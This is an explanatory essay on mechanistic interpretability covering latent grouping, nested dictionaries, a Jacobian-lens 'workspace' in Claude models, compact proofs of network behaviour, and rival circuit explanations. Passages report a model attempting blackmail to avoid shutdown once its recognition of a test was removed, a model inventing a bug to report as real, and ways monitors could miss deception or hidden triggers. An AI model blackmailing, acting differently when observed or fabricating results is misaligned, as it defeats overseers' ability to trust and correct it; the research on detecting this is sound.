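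However, the score holds only for the kinds of input tested. If the network used a different method whenever the first two numbers added up to more than 100, a test with only single-digit numbers could still give 100%. An accuracy of 90% doesn't show whether the other 10% is noise or a second mechanism. Some questions also need more detail than the description contains. For example, the abstract algorithm for modular addition could not predict which sums a network would get wrong.

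The swaps in the Dallas study are a weaker test than an interchange. Birardi and Paulo multiplied the strength of latents, by up to 20 at the default setting, instead of copying values from another run. A successful swap shows that a group of latents can steer the answer, but the group may not carry that information in the same way in an unmodified run. Birardi and Paulo acknowledge that the method doesn't fully identify the model's internal variables.

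A summary can be broadly right but wrong in detail. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the latents for a final 6 on the problem 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 98, which has the last digit it would get from 9 plus 9. By the same logic, reversing the latents for a final 9 should make the last digit 2, from 6 plus 6, but the model answered 91.

### Dictionaries with levels built in

Supernodes regroup related latents that a dictionary has split up. A dictionary could instead learn general and specific latents as separate levels, but ordinary training hinders this through a process called feature absorption.

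One latent might represent US cities and another New York. Both should be active on a text about New York, but the training penalty favours having few active latents. If the New York latent's output also includes the "US city" direction, the reconstruction is just as good without the general latent, which then stops responding to New York. Ameisen and colleagues describe the result as a latent for "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles".

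A researcher who reads the label "US cities" on such a latent has no reason to suspect the gaps, because the latent is active on ordinary examples such as Chicago and Denver. If the concept were deception, the most common or distinctive kind could have its own latent, and a monitor that watched only the general latent would miss it.

Nested dictionaries, known as Matryoshka dictionaries after the Russian dolls, try to prevent this. Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, use one for Gemma 2 2B that has about 32,000 latents in five nested sets. The first set has to give a rough reconstruction of the activations by itself. Each later set reduces the error that the earlier ones leave. In simplified form, the reconstruction part of the loss is

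> loss = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂₅‖²

where x is the activation and x̂ₖ is its reconstruction from the first k sets.

Suppose the "US city" latent is in the first set and the "New York" latent is in the third. If the "US city" latent is inactive on New York, the first two reconstructions lack the information that the text is about a US city, which raises the loss by some amount e. Having one fewer active latent also lowers the sparsity penalty by some amount λ. In an ordinary dictionary, absorption lowers the loss by λ without adding any error. In the nested one, it lowers the loss only if λ is greater than e. Nesting therefore discourages absorption, but absorption can still happen, particularly for general features that make only a small difference to the reconstruction.

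The early latents in Gemma's dictionary tend to be broad. Latent 94 responds to descriptions of public figures, latent 79 to places and scenery, and latent 16 to failure and destruction. But broad latents aren't always meaningful. Latents 44 and 71, for example, respond to the first token of a text. Lepori and colleagues also found that the more general latents best predicted the brain responses of eight people listening to 200 sentences. This is independent evidence that the early levels capture something widely useful about language, but it doesn't show that the language model computes with them.

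A nested dictionary orders latents from general to specific, but it doesn't group the specific latents under the general ones. Researchers would still have to work out that tree. If the general latents are reliable, researchers could start at the top and examine only the branches that matter to them.

### A shared workspace

Both methods build a summary out of many small parts. A more ambitious approach is to look for large-scale organisation in the model itself and describe it directly. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) present a candidate for such organisation in Anthropic's Claude models. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that the brain has many specialised processes and a small shared workspace whose contents are available to all of them.

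They looked for representations that a model could put into words, using a tool they call the Jacobian lens:

> J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ
>
> lens(h_ℓ) = softmax( W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ) )

The first line measures how a small change to the activation h_ℓ at layer ℓ changes the final layer's activation at the same and later positions. This effect is averaged over 1,000 prompts, so it reflects how the model tends to use that activation across texts. In the second line, W_U is the matrix that turns the model's final activation into a score for every token. Ranking these scores gives a list of the tokens that the activation makes the model more likely to output, now or later.

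Each token in the vocabulary has its own direction at each layer. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as everything that a small number of these directions, usually at most 25, can represent in combination.

On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although that word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model uses it, they swapped spider for ant:

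> h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c)

The two columns of V are the directions for spider and ant, and c is the pair of numbers giving how much of each the activation contains. σ swaps the two numbers. An activation with 5 of spider and 1 of ant becomes one with 1 of spider and 5 of ant, with everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

Over 50 questions with a hidden intermediate step like this one, the swap produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These percentages are in effect interchange accuracies for a one-word summary of the model's intermediate step.

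By design, the lens finds directions that affect the model's output, so they might affect the answer by some more direct route. A comparison with probes makes that less likely. Gurnee and colleagues found a direction for each intermediate concept without using the lens, then split it into the parts inside and outside the J-space. The inside part accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials. Swapping the outside part did so in 28%. When they also prevented the outside part from altering the J-space further on, the figure fell to 6%.

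The model can also use the same workspace contents for different purposes. Swapping France for China in the same way changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 such relations, covering countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, and 101 succeeded at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words, perhaps because the lens doesn't capture how the model represents small numbers.

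The model's weights also seem to act more strongly on these directions than on others. In the middle layers, the next MLP block amplifies them up to about ten times as much as random directions. When the 1% of attention heads that best relay J-space contents between positions were disabled, the model could report a concept planted in its activations 9% of the time, down from 54%. Disabling random heads did not lower the rate.

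### What the workspace leaves out

The workspace is small, with about 25 of the token directions typically active at once in layers from roughly 38% to 92% of the way through the model. These active directions account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. When Sonnet 4.5 reads a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words appear in the lens's readout at any point.

Much of the model's work doesn't go through the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced Spanish with French in the J-space. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Removing the ten strongest directions at each position reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero, but hardly affected multiple-choice tests, sentiment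 classification or judgements of grammar. Anthropic writes in its summary that the J-space is not involved in most of what a language model does.

This approach could help keep the effort of interpretation from growing as fast as the network. Every direction comes with a word as its label, so nobody has to interpret it. The number of directions depends on the vocabulary and the number of layers, so a model with ten times as many parameters need not have many more of them. None of the other catalogues of latents has this property. But the approach describes only the contents of the workspace, and the circuits that read and write those contents remain to be explained. For example, the swap shows that the model gets from spider to 8, but it doesn't show how the model looks up the number of legs.

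The labels are also ambiguous. In one test, the word "fake" appeared in the lens when Opus 4.5 recognised that someone had planted false search results. In another, it appeared while Opus 4.6 was inventing a software bug to report as a real discovery. Only the context distinguishes these uses. The lens also misses concepts that take several tokens to express, because each direction stands for a single token, although Gurnee and colleagues have an extension for some of these.

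### Work removed or work postponed

A summary saves effort permanently only if nobody has to go back and examine the components it groups. The eight boxes of the Dallas graph are enough for someone who wants to know which state the model is representing. At a minute each, reading their labels takes eight minutes, while reading all 458 latents would take more than seven and a half hours.

The saving could increase with size if a larger dictionary only divides the same concepts more finely, because each group would gain members while the number of groups stayed the same. If the larger dictionary also adds new concepts, the number of groups will grow too. Testing this would require repeating the grouping on the same prompts with dictionaries and models of several sizes. Birardi and Paulo tested only one dictionary and one model.

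Some exceptions are easy to spot. Error nodes show where a graph has no explanation, and failed swaps show which cases a group doesn't cover. In the Dallas study, for example, swaps to Nevada, Maine, New Hampshire, Vermont and Alaska seldom worked, possibly because the model rarely names their capitals anyway. For exceptions like these, the higher-level description saves work, because a researcher can concentrate on the five states without examining the detail behind the rest of the summary.

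Others give no sign. In an absorbed case, the general latent is simply inactive. The same problem arises when a latent's inactivity helps explain the model's behaviour. Claude 3.5 Haiku has latents that make it decline to answer, and recognising a familiar name suppresses them. If the model then makes something up, it does so partly because those latents are inactive, but an attribution graph shows only active ones. Ameisen and colleagues found the suppressed latents by comparing prompts about real and invented people, so they already had to suspect what was missing.

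A summary of a model's behaviour can be accurate but leave out what the behaviour depends on. Gurnee and colleagues put Sonnet 4.5 in a staged scenario where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, and it never tried to in 180 runs. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", and when the researchers removed the directions for these words, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. The summary "the model declines to blackmail" was true of every ordinary run, but in some cases the refusal depended on the model recognising a test.

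Here the lens revealed the dependence because the recognition was in the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues caution that a well-practised misaligned behaviour might bypass the workspace, much as the model continues a Spanish text without relying on the word "Spanish". The lens's output could then look normal, and researchers would have to search the other nine-tenths of the activations without knowing there was anything to find.

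## The cost of checking a compressed explanation

A short explanation saves effort only if researchers can confirm it without re-examining everything it replaced. Interventions such as activation patching test an explanation on a sample of inputs. A stricter approach uses the explanation to prove something about the network on every input, and the length of the proof measures how much work the checking takes. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using networks small enough to check completely.

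### From an explanation to a proof

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers from different random seeds to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one layer, one attention head and no MLP block. On average, the networks got 99.92% of all possible sequences right.

The explanation is that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. In the sequence 12, 7, 40, 38, the 40 therefore gets about 12 times as much attention as the 38, and the other two get almost none.

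The aim is to prove a statement of the form

> share of sequences the network gets right ≥ b

The proof has two parts. The first is a general argument, which people write once, that a certain program never overstates the accuracy of any network of this design. The second is a run of that program on one network's weights, which outputs b. The run is far longer than the argument, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

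The program can skip work only where the explanation justifies it. Where the explanation leaves something unspecified, the program has to assume the worst case. A better explanation should therefore allow a shorter run, a higher b, or both.

### Brute force against a structured proof

The simplest program runs the network on all 64⁴ sequences, about 16.8 million. This gives the exact accuracy but takes about 140 trillion operations.

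A structured proof, which Gross and colleagues call the cubic proof, needs far fewer cases. An attention head outputs a weighted average of what it copies, and they used this to prove that a network gets a sequence right if it gets certain simpler sequences right. The simpler sequences contain only the largest number, the last number (where the network produces its answer) and at most one other value. The order of the numbers hardly affects these networks, so the program assumes the worst possible order instead of trying every order. That leaves at most 64³ combinations of values, or about 262,000, each in a few versions.

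| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Subcubic | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Subcubic, with the most simplified attention | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |

The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The subcubic proofs use more of the explanation. For example, they treat all numbers well below the largest as alike, because the head barely attends to them. They take about a sixteenth as many operations as the cubic proof, but their guarantee is much weaker.

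Part of that loss comes from finding the worst case of two terms separately. The program may then let the same number take one value in the first term and a different value in the second, which can't happen in a real sequence. Gross and colleagues reduced this loss by moving most of what depends on the shared number into one term. Without that change, the subcubic proof's guarantee was 34.9% rather than 70.2%, for about the same amount of computation.

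Across the 102 proof strategies tried, shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees. Among proofs of the same kind, guarantees were stronger for networks that fitted the explanation more closely, that is, networks whose attention depended almost entirely on the size of the number. A weak guarantee can therefore result from faults in the explanation as well as from the shortness of the proof.

### What the explanation leaves free

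The last column of the table, unexplained dimensionality, measures how much an explanation leaves out. It is the number of values someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour fully, assuming the structure in the explanation is correct.

Brute force treats the network as one lookup table with 64 scores for each of the 64⁴ sequences, or 64⁵ = 2³⁰ values. The cubic proof splits the network into five smaller tables. One lists how much attention each number receives for each possible last number. Based on the network's dimensions, the five tables have 12,800 entries in total, which agrees with the reported figure of about 2¹⁴. If attention depends only on the size of the number, the attention table shrinks from 4,096 entries to a short list.

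Across the strategies, proofs that left fewer dimensions unexplained tended to be shorter, though the relationship was rough. Gross and colleagues could not compress the copying step at all, because they could not explain how a head with 32 dimensions copies 64 different numbers. Every program therefore had to compute the full copying table.

### Why small errors make proofs long

The simplified attention table is very close to the real one. But the real table is a product of several matrices, and a program that uses less compute would simplify each matrix before multiplying. When Gross and colleagues tried this, the guaranteed limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, too large for the proof to guarantee anything useful.

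The leftover parts of the matrices have no visible pattern, so the program must allow for the most harmful way they could combine. Suppose a calculation contains 100 errors, each either +1 or −1 at random. Their sum is typically about 10 in magnitude, but a proof based only on the size of each error has to allow for 100. With 10,000 errors, the typical magnitude is about 100 and the worst case is 10,000, so the gap widens as the network grows. Each layer can also magnify the errors of the one before, which makes the problem worse.

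Proving that the errors cancel would mean examining them in detail, which is the work the short explanation was supposed to save. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks there is no short reason why such errors don't build up. If so, even a correct explanation of a large network could take a lot of work to prove.

### Longer inputs and other tasks

The cubic proof remains practical for longer inputs. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3 took. The cubic proof took under two minutes to guarantee an accuracy of at least 88.4%.

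However, these networks are hardly any bigger than the originals. When Gross and colleagues doubled the range of possible numbers from 64 to 128, for sequences of ten, the cubic proof took about eight times as many operations, although this change can at most double the number of parameters. The number of operations in this proof therefore grows faster than the network. The subcubic proof took only about twice as many operations, but its guarantee fell from 67% to 62%.

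Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, extended the method to an MLP block. They studied networks that add numbers by the Pizza algorithm, which averages two points on a circle and then has to double an angle. Zhong and colleagues had confirmed the doubling by running every input. Yip and colleagues explained how the 512 neurons do it:

> ∫ ReLU( cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ) ) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos w(a+b−c), for φ from −π to π

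The angle φ differs from neuron to neuron. Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle, and together the rectangles approximate the area under the curve, which gives the score for answer c. This explanation is very compact, because adding neurons would only make the rectangles thinner, and one formula would still cover them all.

Yip and colleagues' program calculates an upper bound on the approximation error without running every input. The bound on the relative error was 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency, while the actual error was 3% to 5%. The rectangles overlap in some places and leave gaps in neighbouring ones. The resulting errors partly cancel, but the researchers know no quick way to calculate by how much.

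Wu and colleagues' program for testing their explanation of networks trained on rearrangements took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for brute force. They consider a strong guarantee good evidence for an explanation, but they don't count a weak one as much evidence against it, because the proof itself may be wasteful.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses verification software to find vision-model circuits that provably agree with the full network across a continuous range of inputs. The guarantee covers only the circuit's outputs, so someone still has to explain how it works.

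### Several explanations for one behaviour

Nobody has such proofs for language models, so researchers recognise a known mechanism by testing for its characteristic effects. This is quick, but it goes wrong if different mechanisms pass the same tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) measured how often that can happen in networks small enough to try every possibility.

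Méloux and colleagues studied a network with two hidden layers of three neurons that computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits in the network that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. XOR can be built from simpler logical steps in several ways, such as "either, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". On average, each circuit's activations were consistent with 536 ways of assigning such steps to its neurons.

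They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that could represent the steps of each. Both algorithms reached an interchange accuracy of 100%, and they found 159 ways to map them onto the network. A perfect score on the standard test of a high-level account therefore did not show which algorithm the network used.

The ambiguity grew quickly with network size. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the number of connections rose from 10 to 40, while the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training on several tasks at once reduced the number of interpretations, at least up to four tasks, so a network that performs many tasks may have fewer alternative interpretations.

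To test a larger network, Méloux and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, a subnetwork with ten neurons (including its three inputs) and 21 connections. They found 3,209 valid circuits there. If the earlier layers contain even one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

These counts overstate the practical problem. Two circuits count as different even if they differ by one unimportant connection, and one algorithm counts as several explanations if it can be mapped onto different sets of neurons. But some of the rival explanations do describe different algorithms.

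In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found something similar in GPT-2. They searched for circuits for the John-and-Mary task, with a penalty for reusing connections from a circuit they had already found. This produced two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that always ranked the right name above the wrong one when everything else was set to zero. The circuits shared only 96 connections, about twice as many as expected by chance. Removing either circuit left the rest of the model no better than guessing, so both passed the usual tests of sufficiency and necessity.

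Chen and colleagues conclude that the model normally supports the task in several ways at once. But their search adjusts tens of thousands of on-off switches until the task works, so it may instead assemble a new mechanism from available parts rather than find one that the full model uses. They found a circuit with three connections, and they could still find another good circuit after ruling out any one of the three. In either case, a circuit's success at a task is weak evidence that the model does the task that way.

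### False recognition

The networks that Yip and colleagues studied show how a match with a known algorithm can mislead. Their main example averages the two points, as the Pizza algorithm does, but the Clock formula accounts for 98% of the variation in its scores and the Pizza formula for only 86%. The neurons carry a weaker second wave at twice their main frequency, which strengthens the right answer where the Pizza's scores are weak. A researcher who compared only the scores would name the wrong algorithm, while one who recognised the Pizza from the averaging would expect weaknesses that the second wave largely corrects.

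The same risk applies to a motif such as the induction head. A head that passes the test on repeated random tokens copies the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, at least on that kind of text. The test does not show what the head contributes to an ordinary sentence or what other signals affect it. The choice of attribution method adds uncertainty, since the two methods Li and Subramani compared agreed even less about neurons (a Jaccard index of 0.16) than about components.

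One reply is that further interventions can eliminate wrong explanations. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) gives an example from a small study in which a language model had to choose between two cities as the capital of a country. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, whereas setting random neurons to zero made almost no difference. The effect carried over to rephrased and new questions, so the selected neurons looked like part of a mechanism for recalling capitals.

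Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions, and the preference hardly changed. The activations were nearly the same on every question, so they could not have held much information about any particular capital. This one extra control ruled out an explanation that had passed all the earlier checks. The model depended on a steady signal from these neurons, which setting them to zero had removed.

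More tests can still leave more than one candidate. In a second experiment, Yavuz used questions with an intermediate step, such as naming the villain in the main character's story, and copied 12 neurons' activations from a question about the intermediate answer. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of these neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where copying all 12 activations changed the model's preferred answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it too.

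Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out as well as those it includes. In their experiments, choosing the circuit with the fewest parts did not single out one explanation. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) propose criteria from the philosophy of science. A good explanation should be simple, predict data that its authors had not seen, and be hard to vary, meaning that small changes make it less accurate or more complicated. They consider compact proofs promising by these standards, though Jaburi also worked on the proofs by Wu and colleagues.

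Sometimes there may be no need to choose between two accounts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that models can run several algorithms at once for one task, in which case two different accounts could both be correct. Méloux and colleagues add that any account that predicts or controls the behaviour may be enough for a practical purpose. When the choice does matter, each additional test adds to the work of matching every instance.

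### Typical behaviour and "never"

How much checking an explanation needs depends on what people want to conclude from it. A summary of typical behaviour can leave out rare parts because they hardly change the average, but one exception, however rare, disproves a claim that a model *never* does something.

A proof is often unnecessary for estimating typical behaviour. Gross and colleagues estimated by sampling that their networks for 20 numbers were 99.5% accurate, whereas the cubic proof could guarantee only 88.4%. Sampling required no explanation of the network. But the sample has to resemble the inputs the model will receive, and so does the sample any summary is based on. When Rai and colleagues asked a model about objects at different positions in a list, the circuits for neighbouring positions shared 60% to 76% of their connections. The circuits for the first and eighth positions shared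 only 41%, so a summary based on the first position would not describe the eighth well.

Sampling can't support a claim about every input. Suppose one of the four-number networks responded dangerously to exactly one sequence. Its accuracy would barely change, and a test of 10,000 random sequences would miss that sequence 99.94% of the time.

A proof does better because it covers whole groups of inputs. No sequence in a group that the program certifies can produce a wrong answer, even if an adversary chooses it. But the cubic proof leaves about 787,000 sequences (4.7%) uncertified, although the networks get only about 13,000 wrong on average. Anyone who wants to rule out a dangerous response has to examine all 787,000.

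Running the network on each of those would take about 6.6 trillion operations, roughly 200,000 times as many as the cubic proof. The structured proof and this final check together would take about 1/21 as many operations as brute force, but almost all of them would go into checking the residue. For sequences of 20 numbers, the residue is 11.6% of all sequences, which is far too many to check one at a time.

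Researchers don't need to explain every rare part if they can put an upper limit on its effect. If the right answer scores at least 5 points higher than every wrong one, and the unexplained parts together can reduce that lead by at most 3, the network will still choose the right answer. Wu and colleagues built their proofs on this comparison. It fails when the limit is far higher than the actual effect, as with the errors that Gross and colleagues could not show cancel each other out. Yip and colleagues warn that an unexplained MLP block leaves many free values, which makes it harder to detect anomalies or give strong guarantees.

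A proof also needs an exact definition of the behavior it rules out. "Outputs the wrong maximum" has such a definition, but nobody has written one for "deceives the user" that a program could check on every possible conversation.

Gross and colleagues suggest that future work could replace worst-case guarantees with heuristic ones for the typical case, which might avoid the problem of accumulating errors. Such guarantees could rely on the assumption that unrelated errors mostly cancel. That would be reasonable for a summary of ordinary behaviour, but a hidden response to a rare trigger could depend on those errors adding up instead.
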